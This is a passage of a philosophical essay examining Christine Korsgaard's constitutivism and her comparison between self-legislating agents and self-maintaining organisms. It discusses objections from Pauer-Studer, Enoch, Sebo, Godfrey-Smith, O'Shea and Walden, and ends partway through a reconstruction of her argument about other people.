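Plato's four souls do little to show that Gauguin's action is defective. Korsgaard could call him a tyrannical soul with painting as his obsession, but then every devoted artist would have a tyrannical soul, including those who are kind to their families. And if Gauguin stays in France, he might come to resemble the oligarch, suppressing what he most wants to do and growing more resentful each year. Judged by unity alone, leaving could easily be the better choice. Chappell suggests that the right conclusion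 may be that self-constitution and morality diverge, and that this is "so much the worse for the precepts of morality". Korsgaard can't accept that, since she wants the standards of action to support morality.

### Breaking a rule without leaving the game

Pauer-Studer thinks Korsgaard's account of bad action contradicts her argument for morality. Korsgaard argues that a free will needs a law of its own and that this law is the categorical imperative. But she explains bad action by saying that a free person can take honour or money as her law. If the categorical imperative is what makes someone an autonomous agent, she can't adopt another law in its place, and if she can, autonomy doesn't commit her to morality.

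Korsgaard can reply with her distinction between the categorical imperative and the moral law. Honour is a law of a sort, so the timocratic man satisfies the categorical imperative while breaking the moral law. This removes the contradiction, but it also means that when he surrenders too late or stabs a rival over an insult, he doesn't violate the standard that Korsgaard derives from action alone.

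Pauer-Studer's repair starts by distinguishing two kinds of rule. Constitutive rules make up a practice, while regulative rules guide the people taking part in it. If a chess player moves a pawn sideways by mistake, her opponent corrects her and the game goes on. If she keeps doing it, he will eventually tell her that she has stopped playing chess.

Pauer-Studer applies this to Kant's idea of a realm of ends, a community in which rational beings treat one another as ends and live under common laws. The principle of acting as a member of such a community is constitutive of morality, though not of agency. Kant's tests, such as asking whether everybody could act on your maxim, are regulative rules within morality. A man who breaks a promise to avoid a dull dinner violates a regulative rule but remains a moral agent. Someone who rejects morality altogether may lose his identity as a moral agent,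 but he can still act.

This answers Silverstein's complaint about degrees, because the promise-breaker is fully an agent and the rule fully applies to him. It also removes a problem in Korsgaard's reply about the Mafioso. She had said that whether he gives up his code depends on "how much of the light of reflection is on". Pauer-Studer objects that morality's authority can't vary with how much the Mafioso reflects.

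Pauer-Studer accepts that the repair can't show that everyone who acts is committed to morality. It instead offers reasons to join the moral practice, mainly that people affect one another's lives and that without common rules each would be subject to other people's arbitrary wills. Most people would find that a good reason, but a Mafioso with enough armed friends might not. On this account, the organism model also no longer helps explain morality, because a person who leaves a practice remains intact as an agent, just as a chess player does when she stops playing.

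### Why be an agent?

In *Agency, Shmagency* (2006), Enoch asks whether someone could decline to be an agent, as the Mafioso can decline to take part in morality. He imagines a sceptic who accepts Korsgaard's claim that acting involves constituting oneself, but who is content to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but without the aim of self-constitution. If Korsgaard tells the sceptic that something he did was hardly an action, he can reply that she may call it whatever she likes. To persuade him, she would have to give him a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, and constitutivism was supposed to make such further reasons unnecessary.

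Korsgaard replies that nobody has this choice. A man who stays in bed all day to avoid acting has decided to stay in bed. *Practical Reason and the Unity of Agency* quotes her as saying that choosing not to act makes not acting "a kind of action". Even the sceptic seems to ask his question as an agent, because he wants a reason to go one way rather than the other, and agents look for reasons before deciding.

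In *Shmagency Revisited* (2011), Enoch develops the rejoinder that being unable to leave an activity doesn't give anyone a reason to care about its standards. Suppose a man can't stop playing chess. Trying to checkmate his opponent is part of playing chess, so he can't stop trying to do that either, but he can still wonder whether there is any reason to do it. Similarly, a smoker's inability to stop wanting cigarettes doesn't show that he has a good reason to smoke.

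Korsgaard would say that the chess player can look for a reason outside chess, but that no one can look for a reason outside agency. On her view, reasons come from the principles of agents, so it makes no sense to ask for a reason that would apply to someone who isn't an agent yet. This is a good reply if she is right about where reasons come from, but Enoch won't accept it because he thinks reasons exist independently of anyone's will. Their dispute is then about what a reason is, which Silverstein thought constitutivists still needed to explain.

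It also matters how much of agency is inescapable. Korsgaard (2014), in *The Normative Constitution of Agency*, distinguishes two senses of agency. In the first, natural sense, someone is an agent when certain of his mental states cause his movements. In the second, he constitutes his agency by following laws. In her view, someone who is an agent only in the natural sense has a problem, because his movements won't count as his own doing until he unifies himself by following the laws of reason. A shmagent might be a natural agent who is moved by his wants and doesn't mind whether he counts as the cause.

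Nobody who can reflect could live entirely like that, since sooner or later he would have to choose between two things he wanted. But he could be content with very little unity. Jeremy is already an agent, and he can ask why he should be more of one. Korsgaard's two replies are hard to combine here. To allow for bad action, she says that people can be agents to a greater or lesser degree. But then people are bound only to be agents to some degree, and that gives Jeremy no reason to become more unified.

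A giraffe can't ask why it should go on being a giraffe, and it doesn't need an answer, because its hunger and fear already keep it eating and running. Aristotle's fire is to an organism roughly what a shmagent is to an agent. It feeds itself and keeps going without keeping to any definite form, and nobody thinks it ought to become an organism. So the comparison with living things shows how an activity can have a standard that nobody chose to adopt. A giraffe with pneumonia is doing badly whether or not anyone has a reason to want giraffes. But the comparison doesn't show why a creature that can question its own activity should care about doing it well. People can ask Enoch's question because they have reflective distance, which Korsgaard thinks other animals lack.

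### What Aristotle's virtues can't do

In 2019 Korsgaard used Aristotle's virtues to show how something can satisfy her constitution requirement without satisfying her self-constitution requirement. A thing satisfies the first by meeting a standard well enough to be of its kind, but the second also requires it to make itself a thing of that kind.

Korsgaard (2008), in *Aristotle on Function and Virtue*, started from the Greek idea that a virtue is a quality that makes you good at performing your function. For Aristotle the human function is rational activity, so she asked how moral virtues like courage could contribute to that. A man with no courage or self-control at all, for example, couldn't carry out any decision past the first fright or temptation, and it would be hard to say that he ever really chose anything. If some degree of virtue is necessary for rational activity, the virtues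 meet the constitution requirement. Korsgaard suggests that the *Nicomachean Ethics* gives grounds for this view.

Aristotle can also make sense of bad action. He compares a weak-willed man to a city that has good laws but doesn't apply them, and a wicked man to a city that applies its laws but has bad ones. This is very close to what Korsgaard says about the wrong law. It is harder to explain why the wicked man is responsible for having bad laws.

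In Aristotle's account, people acquire their virtues and vices largely through upbringing and habit. He considers the objection that everyone pursues what seems good to them, but nobody controls what seems good to them, because that depends on their character. He answers that we are each somehow responsible for our own character. Korsgaard cites the objection and doesn't think Aristotle can answer it, because the virtues as he describes them don't satisfy the self-constitution requirement.

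Korsgaard claims that conforming to the principles of agency makes someone an agent in the first place, and makes her the particular agent she is. Aristotle's defenders could reply that on his view people become just by doing just acts, which closely resembles self-constitution. But a boy who learns courage by standing his ground, probably because someone told him to, could already act before he was brave. His practice gives an existing agent a better character. On Korsgaard's view, a person has no finished character behind her principles that someone else produced and that she could blame for them.

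Korsgaard says in a note that she once asked Michael Bratman, an American philosopher who explains agency in terms of intentions and plans, whether an intention caused by post-hypnotic suggestion would be just as much the person's own as any other. Bratman said yes, but Korsgaard wants a theory on which an intention isn't a person's own merely because it is in her head.

Korsgaard doesn't claim that this makes anyone ultimately responsible. It wouldn't justify an omnipotent God in sending a bad person to hell forever, because that would depend on how the person came to have her principles. Korsgaard says she doesn't regard this as a loss. But it brings her closer to Aristotle than the contrast suggests, since neither of them can trace a person's principles back to a choice that was independent of the person's upbringing.

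Meeting the self-constitution requirement can't be enough to make an agent responsible. A giraffe makes itself a giraffe by living as one, so on Korsgaard's account it seems to meet the requirement as well as any person does. Yet nobody blames a giraffe for its actions. Korsgaard thinks people are responsible because they can also choose the principles by which they hold themselves together.

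## 2018–2022: selves, death and the organism's point of view

In *Self-Constitution*, Korsgaard describes a giraffe as maintaining mainly its body, arranged so that it can go on feeding. In 2018, in the paper *Animal Selves and the Good* and the book *Fellow Creatures*, which shares its title with her 2004 lecture, she says instead that a conscious animal maintains a self and has a function from its own point of view. She made this change while working out a theory of what it is for something to be good, in reply to an objection she had raised against herself.

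### The whetstone and the thirsty antelope

Korsgaard begins with a puzzle about the word "good". We call a sharp knife good because knives are for cutting. We also call lives good, but a life isn't for anything, so it is unclear what standard we are using.

Her solution starts by separating functional good from final good. A thing is functionally good when it has the properties that let it perform its function well, and whatever helps it keep those properties is functionally good *for* it. A whetstone is good for a knife in this sense, even though a knife has no point of view. Final good is what is worth having for its own sake, and Korsgaard thinks it is always good from the point of view of some creature. A cow's life isn't good for the cow just because a farmer values it for the milk.

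Aristotle took a plant's function to be staying alive and reproducing. Rain and sunshine help it do this, so they are functionally good for it, though a plant doesn't experience anything as good or bad.

An animal, as Korsgaard uses the word, is an organism that perceives its surroundings and acts on what it perceives. Acting this way keeps it alive only if it finds things welcome or unwelcome roughly according to whether they are good or bad for it. An antelope short of water feels thirsty, is attracted to a pool when it sees one, and feels relief when it drinks. Water would be functionally good for the antelope anyway, but the antelope also pursues it as an end. That makes water a final good, so Korsgaard says that final good "came into the world with animals".

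Korsgaard doesn't think there is a sharp line between pursuing an end and merely behaving in a useful way. If a stupid fish keeps biting at floating tinsel, it hardly matters whether we say that it is trying to eat or just snapping at something bright. But a cleverer fish that stops biting once it finds the tinsel inedible was trying to eat.

On this theory, we judge whether an animal's life is good by what helps the animal function well, not by pleasure, and we look at it as the animal does, as worth having for its own sake. In her *Précis of fellow creatures* (2022), Korsgaard says that the good is a creature's well-functioning. Pleasure guides a healthy animal towards what is good for it, and enjoying the right things is also part of functioning well. The human case is more complicated because a person also maintains her practical identity.

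In *The Origin of the Good and Our Animal Nature* (2020), Korsgaard compares this theory with two rivals. The English philosopher G. E. Moore held that goodness is simply a property some things have, which doesn't explain why they have it. Hedonists identify the good with pleasure, and Korsgaard thinks they are right that a creature's good must be something it can experience as good. But she objects that utilitarian hedonists add up the pleasures of different creatures, when the total isn't good for anyone. On her own theory, final goods exist because there are animals.

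### Built to die

Korsgaard's theory depends on organisms having functions, and many people think Darwin showed that they have none. She sees that it isn't enough to repeat that a function needs no designer. All organisms die, so if their function is to maintain themselves, they are very bad at it. Evolution explains this, because organisms only have to survive until they have reproduced for their species to continue. But then it is unclear why we should say that the individual maintains itself. At most the species maintains itself, and species die out too.

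The main difficulty is that most animals age and die even if no accident kills them. Accidents are less of a problem, since they can destroy anything made of matter. A few species, possibly including hydras and one kind of jellyfish, may die only by accident. Aging and death may be good for the species, because a constant supply of slightly different individuals helps it adapt. If so, death is part of the animal's form, and growing weak in old age is part of how a giraffe normally lives.

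Korsgaard admits that the line between an accident and a failure of self-maintenance is "a little bit wobbly". A body that heals a grazed knee seems to be maintaining itself, so it is hard to say why a body that can't recover from a meteorite strike isn't failing to maintain itself.

If individual organisms have no function, nothing is functionally good for them, so animals have no functional goods to turn into final goods by pursuing them. This also threatens Korsgaard's model of agency. If a giraffe's body is organised to last about as long as is needed to pass on its genes, she can't say that a person keeps herself an agent in the way a giraffe keeps itself a giraffe.

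### Function from a point of view

Her answer is that anyone who says what a thing's function is speaks from some point of view:

1. A knife is for cutting from the point of view of people who sometimes have to cut things. This doesn't conflict with anything a scientist could discover about the knife.
2. A conscious animal has a point of view of its own, from which water is welcome when it is thirsty.
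3. It may have genes that make it age, but they don't make it seek old age or enjoy it.
4. So ageing and death are not normally part of its final good.
5. Therefore they are not part of its functional good either, and we can still say that it functions by keeping itself going.

Korsgaard gives the same answer in 2022: organisms have this function from their own point of view, which they acquired as the conscious self evolved. In an Oxford handout on the human good, she says more generally that the concept of a function "belongs to the perspective of agency".

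The fifth step looks circular, a problem Korsgaard raises herself. She explained final good as functional good that an animal experiences and pursues, but then uses final good to decide what counts as functional good. She can't solve it by saying that an animal's final good is whatever appeals to it, because animals make mistakes. Human beings evolved to crave salt and fat, which was useful when lean times were coming. For people who always have enough to eat, a blander diet would be better, even though they don't want it. If it were better only because it served the species, we would have to ask whether people are also mistaken in not craving death.

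She replies that consciousness changes what the animal is. Once a creature has a point of view, it has a self, and the self becomes essential to its identity. When a woman says that something is good for her, she is talking about an embodied self that perceives, acts and is more or less unified over time. Her functional good is then "what maintains the aspects of me that support my having a self". The blander diet is good for her because it will give her more years to see her friends and finish what she has started. Ageing is bad for her, even if it benefits her genes, because it damages the body and mind that her self depends on.

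This explains why people can be wrong about salt without being wrong about death. It doesn't quite remove the circularity, because Korsgaard's account still begins with organisms that had a functional good before any of them had a point of view, and the objection was about those organisms. She could explain the beginning by causes alone, without the idea of a function, by saying that creatures that liked water and shrank from fire left more offspring than creatures that didn't. Functional and final good would then arrive together, when some of these creatures had selves. That is coherent, but it gives up the simple view that a good plants already have becomes a final good once animals feel and pursue it.

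Some animals' lives fit the answer badly. Pacific salmon stop feeding, struggle upriver to spawn, and die soon afterwards. Korsgaard lists eagerness to mate among the signs of a well-functioning animal, yet spawning ends whatever self a salmon has. She could say that the salmon's aim is to spawn, not to die. That is true, but then its final good includes something that does nothing to maintain its self. Reproduction had no clear counterpart in her 2009 account of agency, and it is no easier to place here.

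### The acting self and the knowing self

Aristotle's point about fire was that self-maintenance must keep some definite form. Korsgaard now proposes that for a conscious animal this form is a unified point of view, which in human beings has two sides. The acting self is unified to the extent that a person can pursue her ends effectively and keep up her projects, relationships and values. Korsgaard calls this unity integrity. The knowing self is unified to the extent that she fits what she perceives into one picture of her surroundings, in which she can find her way around. By forming this picture, she also unifies herself as the one subject who has it. A woman who has promised to visit her brother on Sunday, for example, needs both to stand by the promise when Sunday comes and to know where he lives.

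Other animals have this kind of unity to varying degrees. A tiger that stays downwind of her prey has some sense of where she is in relation to it. An animal that has built a burrow has a place to return to after foraging. A dog that people have often beaten becomes fearful or aggressive, even if it remembers no particular beating, because its past has changed how it experiences the world. The more an animal's experiences build on one another in this way, the more sense it makes to say that it has a good or bad life, rather than a string of good and bad moments. Korsgaard suggests that death may matter less to an animal without much of an ongoing self, though she says in a note that she is ambivalent about this.

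The change from bodies to selves partly solves one of the difficulties about bad action. Korsgaard needs agency to come in degrees, but a giraffe with pneumonia is as much a giraffe as any other. A self can be more or less unified, so it is a better model for an agent in this respect. But a goldfish's experiences are less connected than a chimpanzee's, and that doesn't make it a bad goldfish. These differences between animals therefore don't supply the standard in Korsgaard's account of action, where an act is worse as an action the less it unifies the person.

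Korsgaard still holds that human beings have to work for their unity more than other animals do. Sebo (2019), a philosopher at New York University, describes this difference in a review of *Fellow Creatures*. Rational beings construct their selves by explicitly endorsing what is good for them, while other animals do so passively and implicitly.

### Whose standard, and whose good?

Sebo disagrees with Korsgaard about where the standard for a creature's functioning comes from. She holds that reasoning is part of how human beings function, so a human being who can't reason is defectively rational, whereas a dog is non-rational. Sebo replies that people who lack this ability have different needs and interests, and so can have a different form of life. With the right support, they can function well by the standard of that form of life.

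Her own revision makes this objection harder to answer. If a creature has its function from its own point of view, it is unclear why how its species usually functions should settle what counts as a defect. Suppose a man has never been able to reason about principles, but he enjoys his days and is attached to the people who look after him. Korsgaard can say that creatures are sometimes wrong about their own good, as people are when they eat too much salt. But a better diet supports the self a person already has. Being able to reason about principles might give this man a very different self, and Korsgaard argues elsewhere that we can't benefit animals by extensively changing their natures, because that only replaces them with other animals.

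In *Further Thoughts on Fellow Creatures*, Godfrey-Smith (2021) questions what Korsgaard builds on final good, but not her account of function. Korsgaard argues that when we choose to pursue what is good for us, we treat it as good absolutely, meaning good from everyone's point of view. She thinks this makes it part of a shared good that everyone can pursue together. Godfrey-Smith thinks she conflates two ideas. Other people may see that anyone in my position would have reason to do what I am doing, but it doesn't follow that they have any reason to want me to succeed. For example, if you and I each plan to take the other's poorly guarded possessions, we can both see the sense in the other's plan.

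Godfrey-Smith makes the same point about belief. I can see that I would share your conclusion if I had your evidence, and still have no inclination to share it on the evidence I have. This weakens Korsgaard's argument that reasons for belief are public, which she had hoped to extend to reasons for action. The objection seems right, and resembles the one about the two people who each have a private reason to shoot. A creature's point of view explains how something can be good for that creature, but more argument is needed to show why that should matter to anyone else.

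Korsgaard doesn't say that everything good for someone is worth promoting. In *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, a book in progress, Korsgaard (2025) gives the example of a steely heart and a steady aim, which are good for a man who hopes to earn his living as an assassin, though nobody is obliged to train him to have them. She thinks we ordinarily have moral reasons to promote other people's good, but Godfrey-Smith asks where those reasons come from.

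### What becomes of plants

The revision has a serious drawback. If functions exist only from a point of view, and nothing strikes a tree as welcome or unwelcome, a tree has no function of its own, even though it is Kant's example of a natural purpose and one of the clearest cases of self-maintenance. The same goes for bacteria, and probably for sponges, which Korsgaard says don't fit her definition of an animal very well.

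If a fungus is rotting an oak's roots, we want to say that this is bad for the oak. On the revised account, somebody else has to supply the point of view, as people do for knives. A forester who wants the timber could supply it, but a beetle that feeds on dead wood would have a very different one. We also don't simply mean that the rot is bad for us, because a gardener will agree that rain is good for weeds she wants dead. Perhaps we imagine what the oak would want if it could want anything. We would then be attributing a function to the oak by analogy with ourselves, which is close to what Kant thought we do with all organisms.

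The 2025 selections don't settle the matter. Korsgaard says there that "the good came into existence with life", which seems to include plants again. She could mean that functional good came with life and final good came later, with animals. But she also says that everything good is good for someone, by which she means "at least primarily" a human being or an animal. She adds that this relation looks like a kind of goodness only to creatures that see some things as worth aiming at. Tools are easy to fit into this view. A hammer is good because it makes a creature with arms and hands better at driving nails, and it would be no use to a fish. An oak in a forest that nobody visits is harder to fit, because it has no user.

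Excluding plants matters for the argument about agency, because Korsgaard was using organisms to explain what agents are. If things have functions only from the perspective of agency, she can't use an organism's function as an independent example of a standard that comes from self-maintenance. Someone who doubts that agents are subject to such standards can raise the same doubt about giraffes. This may not worry Korsgaard if Kohler is right that she already counted the giraffe as an agent in 2009, since she was then comparing two kinds of agent all along. But the oak was the example that didn't presuppose agency, and she can no longer use it on the revised account.

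## Is self-legislation a higher-order self-maintenance?

Even without the oak, Korsgaard can compare people with many animals. How much the comparison supports her account depends on how similar she thinks people and animals are.

Korsgaard's comparison can be read in three ways. On the continuation reading, a person who gives herself a law is doing what every animal does, but with additional means. A giraffe keeps itself going with a tongue and a stomach, and a person keeps herself going with those and with principles as well. On the genus reading, the animal and the person do different things of one general kind, just as walking and swimming are both ways of getting about but swimming is not a form of walking. The general kind would be unity through a thing's own form, which the thing keeps up by its own activity. On the illustration reading, the organism only helps us picture how something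 could make itself, and the argument about action would be just as good without it.

If the continuation reading is right, we should be able to judge a person's principles by how well they keep a human animal alive and functioning, and a principle that shortens her life would look like a defect. On the genus reading, her principles have their own standard, and the organism shows only that such standards can come from a thing's own activity. On the illustration reading, the comparison with the organism gives no support to Korsgaard's account, so objections to the comparison don't weaken the account.

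### What Korsgaard wrote

The best evidence for the continuation reading is a note in the 2018 paper on animal selves, where Korsgaard describes a human being as a creature "whose self-maintenance includes the maintenance of" a practical identity. She also says there that an organism's function is more or less to preserve the way of functioning characteristic of its kind. People characteristically function by choosing on principle, so a person who preserves her ability to choose on principle would be preserving her kind's way of functioning, as other organisms do.

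But the word "includes" doesn't settle the question. Korsgaard may mean only that a human being has two things to maintain, just as a household budget can include both food and fire insurance without insurance being a kind of food.

In another note to the same paper, Korsgaard says that human beings take a much more active part in their own unity, "in their self-constitution", than the other animals do. If she means this literally, the other animals constitute themselves too, which rules out the illustration reading but fits the other two. Her 2019 paper gives some support to the genus reading, because it says that an agent makes herself into the particular agent she is by conforming to the standards of agency. Living up to the standards for giraffes makes an animal a giraffe, but doesn't make it this giraffe rather than its sister.

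Khurana lists Korsgaard's 2009 chapter on life among the works that use the laws of living things to explain how a law can be one's own, and works out what living things and self-legislating agents would have in common. Spring prompts a migrating bird to fly north, but it has no such effect on a lump of matter of the same size and composition. The bird's form of life gives the season its significance, so the bird acts on a law of its own. Autonomy must require more than this, because a computer that turns itself off when its battery is low also follows its own inner nature. Khurana adds that the thing must bring its law about, as the bird does and the computer doesn't.

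Even so, Khurana suspects that living things may be laws to themselves only from our point of view, since it is doubtful that they grasp their norms as norms. Khurana cites Hegel's view that a living thing already has this structure, but only a self-conscious being has it for itself. This makes clear how the two species differ on the genus reading. A bird and a person each have a law of their own, but the person also knows that she has one, so she can ask whether to keep it.

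The illustration reading also has some support. In 1999 Korsgaard had already argued for self-constitution from Plato's city and Kant's imperative. When she brought organisms into the book, she discussed life shortly before the paradox of self-constitution, as if she needed it mainly to solve the paradox. Someone with another solution could leave organisms out. But this shows only that the argument does not need them, and Korsgaard's later papers suggest that she came to think the likeness between agents and organisms was real.

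### Closure of constraints

All three readings use "self-maintenance" loosely, but some theorists of biology have made the term more exact. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes their organisational approach, which explains purposes in nature by how organisms maintain and determine themselves. Its proponents, among them Maël Montévil and Matteo Mossio, start from Kant's idea of a natural purpose, but unlike Kant they hold that organisms really are purposive.

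In their terms, a constraint shapes a process without being used up while the process runs. A garden hose, for example, constrains the flow of water. A set of constraints is closed when each one depends on at least one other in the set and helps produce or maintain at least one other.

The heart and the arteries are a simple example. The heart drives the blood and the arteries channel it, and a minute of blood flow uses up neither. Over months and years, though, both need upkeep. Arteries carry oxygen and nutrients to the heart muscle, and the heart's pumping supplies the artery walls, so each helps maintain the other. A full description would add the lungs, the gut and much else. A garden hose isn't part of such a set, because the water it carries does nothing to repair it. A fire isn't closed in this way either, because it spreads to the next log without building lasting parts that rebuild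 one another.

For Kant, we can understand how an organism's parts produce one another only by thinking of them as following an idea of the whole. This requirement would be awkward for Korsgaard, because a person has no plan of her finished self when she begins to act on principles. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* argues that the organisational approach requires only that the parts produce one another, without a prior plan. A person could therefore be self-maintaining in this sense.

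Korsgaard doesn't apply this definition to people, so this is a reconstruction. Suppose Marta makes it a rule to keep her promises and another to listen when her friends criticise her. Each rule shapes many decisions and remains in force after each one. Listening helps her keep her promises, because her friends tell her when she starts finding excuses to cancel things. Keeping her promises helps her keep those friends. If she dropped either rule, the other would probably decay. The two rules seem to support each other as the heart and arteries do, and neither had to be complete before the other could begin. The definition also explains how a person can break down after giving up one principle that seemed minor.

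But the definition fits some people it shouldn't. A gambler borrows to cover his losses, lies to hide the borrowing, and gambles again to pay the money back before anyone finds out. Each habit keeps another going, and the set may last for years. Yet he is a poor example of self-government, and he might say himself that he desperately wants to stop. Organs maintain one another without anyone's approval, but on Korsgaard's view a person has to accept her principles as reasons. One principle can sustain another without justifying it, or the reverse.

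Another difficulty is that some principles need hardly any upkeep from the others. A man may be resolved never to inform on a friend and go forty years without a chance to do so. His resolution lasts mostly because of his brain, which his body feeds. We could therefore include his body in the set along with his principles, as the continuation reading suggests. His rule of seeing the dentist twice a year would then belong to the set, because it depends on his body and helps to maintain it. His resolution about informing also depends on his body, but it does nothing to maintain it and might one day get him killed, so the definition excludes it. Taken strictly, the continuation reading would therefore count the rule about the dentist as self-legislation but not the resolution, even though the resolution is the principle he cares about most.

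### What the organism and the agent each keep up

| | Organism | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| What it maintains | A body able to go on maintaining itself; in conscious animals, also a unified point of view | Her unity as the one who acts, with her projects and commitments |
| How | Feeding, healing, replacing worn parts | Choosing what to do on principles she accepts |
| Where the form comes from | Inheritance | Mostly other people at first, then her own acceptance or refusal |
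| Whether the individual can revise it | No, though growth may change the body greatly | Yes, as long as she can still act on some principle |
| What failure is | Illness and, at the limit, death | Drift, inner conflict or a bad law, usually with some agency left |

The organism's side is less tidy than the table makes it look. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* discusses a rare butterfly that is half male and half female. It might be a defective blue butterfly, a different kind of butterfly, or evidence that blue butterflies vary more than we thought. The question is how to interpret what we see, so looking more closely at the butterfly won't settle it. Biologists therefore also revise their idea of the form a creature should have. But the butterfly takes no part in that revision, whereas a person who has begun to doubt her principles has to decide for herself whether she has gone wrong or outgrown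 them.

### A prisoner, a councillor and a nobleman

Suppose the police order a prisoner to sign a false statement that a dead colleague was a spy. The colleague has no family, and the statement will harm nobody. The police will shoot the prisoner if he refuses, but he refuses anyway because he doesn't put his name to lies. Korsgaard needs to make sense of his refusal, since she said in 1992 that morality can require hard things of us, including sacrifice.

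The continuation reading does not explain the prisoner's refusal well, because by refusing he ends every process that keeps him alive. Some animals also die for their young, and Korsgaard allows that an organism's function may be to maintain its species as well as itself, but the prisoner's refusal protects nobody. It could be said to maintain his practical identity, but only until he dies tomorrow. If he wanted to keep that identity in existence for as long as possible, he should sign and spend the next thirty years recovering his self-respect. Korsgaard thinks that violating a fundamental identity can be as bad as death or worse, but this does not answer the objection, because some people recover from such a violation.

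The genus reading can accommodate the prisoner only if the genus isn't self-preservation. Eating helps a giraffe survive to next week, whereas the prisoner's refusal keeps him a unified agent only until the morning. Both act in a way that keeps to their form while they exist. This usually helps the giraffe survive, but it doesn't help the prisoner do so.

The opposite case is someone who stays alive but loses his integrity. A city councillor tells tenants he will cap rents and tells landlords he won't. He more or less believes it each time, and he votes with whoever spoke to him last. He sleeps well, knows his way around town and is fond of his children. In the terms of the 2018 paper, his knowing self is in good order but his acting self isn't. A defender of the continuation reading could compare him to a giraffe with a bad leg, whose self-maintenance has partly failed. But a bad leg endangers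 the rest of the giraffe, while the councillor's pliability may help him stay alive by keeping him in a job with a good salary and excellent medical care.

The councillor also causes trouble for the illustration reading, on which the organism and Plato's city are two pictures of the same thing and we can use whichever is clearer. When a city's constitution collapses, many citizens are left, but a councillor who loses his integrity is still one animal, with one point of view, who can be thirsty or frightened and for whom things can go well or badly. His impulses already belong to somebody. Korsgaard's agent has to form herself out of a self like this, and the comparison with a city can't show that. The organism is therefore more than an illustration, even if agency takes more than being an organism.

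In Parfit's story, the Russian nobleman eventually asks his wife to let him revoke his gift of land, and she refuses because she thinks only the young man she made the promise to could release her. Korsgaard thinks that the young nobleman is at war with himself. He would be a model agent if being an agent meant holding on to a particular form, since he foresaw decay and protected himself against it, as a healthy body resists an infection. But Korsgaard argued in 1989 that a person's reasons for regarding his future self as the same agent are practical rather than metaphysical. If so, the nobleman can't just announce that the conservative he expects to become will be somebody else. He still has to lead that man's life, and he is refusing to cooperate with him in leading it.

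The definition of closure helps show what is wrong with his plan as self-maintenance. His ideals produced the document, but it does nothing to sustain them. It ensures that the peasants get the land after he has stopped caring whether they do. If he had wanted to remain a socialist, he would have done better to keep up with friends who would argue with him, as Marta does.

The nobleman's case also shows that the genus reading needs amending. If a person's form is the set of principles she holds now, then anyone who changes her mind fails to maintain herself, and the nobleman is right to be afraid. Korsgaard needs a person to maintain her ability to govern herself by principles that she can also share with her later self, even if the content of those principles changes. A caterpillar that becomes a moth changes greatly but still maintains itself, because being a moth is part of how its kind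 lives. People have no similar life cycle that determines whether young socialists should become conservatives.

With these two amendments, the genus reading fits all three cases better than the other readings do. A person and an animal each maintain a form through the activity that the form makes possible. But the person need not be trying to last, and her form leaves open most of what she will care about. The likeness is much weaker than the example of a giraffe eating leaves suggests, and Korsgaard still faces a difficulty about persons that doesn't arise for giraffes.

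### Which law to give oneself

A giraffe never has to choose a form to maintain. O'Shea argues that a person who does have to choose faces a dilemma. If norms already tell her which law to give herself, giving it to herself is redundant. If there are no such norms, her choice is arbitrary, and it is hard to see how an arbitrary choice could bind her.

O'Shea separates the question of why anyone should legislate for herself from the question of how she should do it. Korsgaard answers the first by saying that people can't avoid choosing and that choosing requires a principle. This doesn't help with the second. A young man may agree that he needs some practical identity and still not know whether to be a soldier or a nurse. Korsgaard makes the second question harder to answer by insisting that reflection may stop only when it is impossible, unnecessary or incoherent to ask "why?" again. She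 complains that realists, who believe in reasons that exist independently of us, simply refuse to go further at this point. But the young man can keep asking why he should be a nurse, and she can't show him where to stop either.

O'Shea suggests that Korsgaard could reply that the moral law requires some identities and forbids others, but leaves many optional, like being a hip-hop fan or a student of German. A person is free to choose any optional identity that is morally permissible and fits with her other identities. So her choices aren't arbitrary where it matters.

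O'Shea objects that most of our hard thinking concerns the identities in the middle. If you would rather read W. G. Sebald than Iris Murdoch on the train, that is reason enough to do it. But someone who asks whether she has become the sort of person she ought to be may have political, aesthetic or intellectual considerations in mind, which are neither moral requirements nor mere preferences. If only her endorsement counts, the answer depends on whatever happened to form her preferences. Korsgaard wants a stronger constraint than that, but some philosophers accept this result. O'Shea cites Sharon Street, for whom a person's existing judgements rule out very little besides inconsistency. She can't consistently require herself both to maximise profit always and never to profit from unsafe working conditions, but she could adopt either rule.

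Korsgaard's best reply seems to start from Khurana's point that a law can be mine because it expresses my nature, without my having imposed it in a lawless first act. Nobody legislates from nothing. A teacher wondering whether to take a better-paid job in sales already has friends, a body with needs, and several things she has been trying to do for years. If, as Korsgaard held in 2018, what is good for the teacher is what supports her having a self, she also has something to find out. For example, if the new job means moving house every year, she can ask whether she would still have any friends. She isn't consulting a preference, because she could get the answer wrong.

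This accounts for some of what lies between the moral law and mere liking. But the teacher can still coherently ask whether these friendships are worth keeping, and the gambler's lies show that fitting in with the rest of a life doesn't always count in something's favour. Korsgaard would have to say that questions like the teacher's don't need an unconditional answer. That is sensible, because hardly any teacher needs proof from the nature of agency that she ought to go on teaching. But if Korsgaard can do without an unconditional answer here, it's less clear why a realist may not do the same.

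O'Shea proposes a realist alternative, in which a person makes a law her own by grasping why it already has authority over her. He finds this view in Christian Wolff, a German philosopher of the generation before Kant, who held that a reasonable man is a law to himself because his reason shows him what the law of nature requires. O'Shea adds that understanding may not be enough. Someone who accepts a law but still deeply resists it is estranged from herself, and she has to work it into her character and feelings. Doing so is very close to self-constitution, and to the way Kant's tree turns the foreign matter it absorbs into its own substance. So even if O'Shea is right that the authority of laws doesn't come from us, the comparison with organisms may still describe how a person comes to live by them.

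### Whether an agent needs other agents

Nothing in the comparison so far has required more than one person. Walden (2018), in *Morality, Agency, and Other People*, finds it surprising that constitutivists who hope to derive morality from agency start with an agent who seems able to succeed by herself. Korsgaard describes the ideal of agency as "inserting yourself into the causal order" to make a genuine difference. Walden points out that your success at this seems to depend on you and your surroundings. Your unity could come to depend on another person if, for example, you fell in love with somebody who hates your religion, but agency doesn't require you to fall in love.

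Korsgaard tries to bring in other people near the end of *Self-Constitution*. Walden reconstructs her argument roughly like this:

1. To interact with someone, in the strong sense of deciding and acting together, I must respect her humanity. When a teacher and a student arrange to meet, each has to treat the other's reasons as bearing on her own case, and if either fails to turn up, both have failed.
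2. I can't avoid interacting with myself, because I have to act together with my later self.
3. I can't decide in advance to interact only with myself, or only with some chosen group, because our actions make us who we are and the boundaries between us don't exist yet.
4. So I must respect everyone's humanity.

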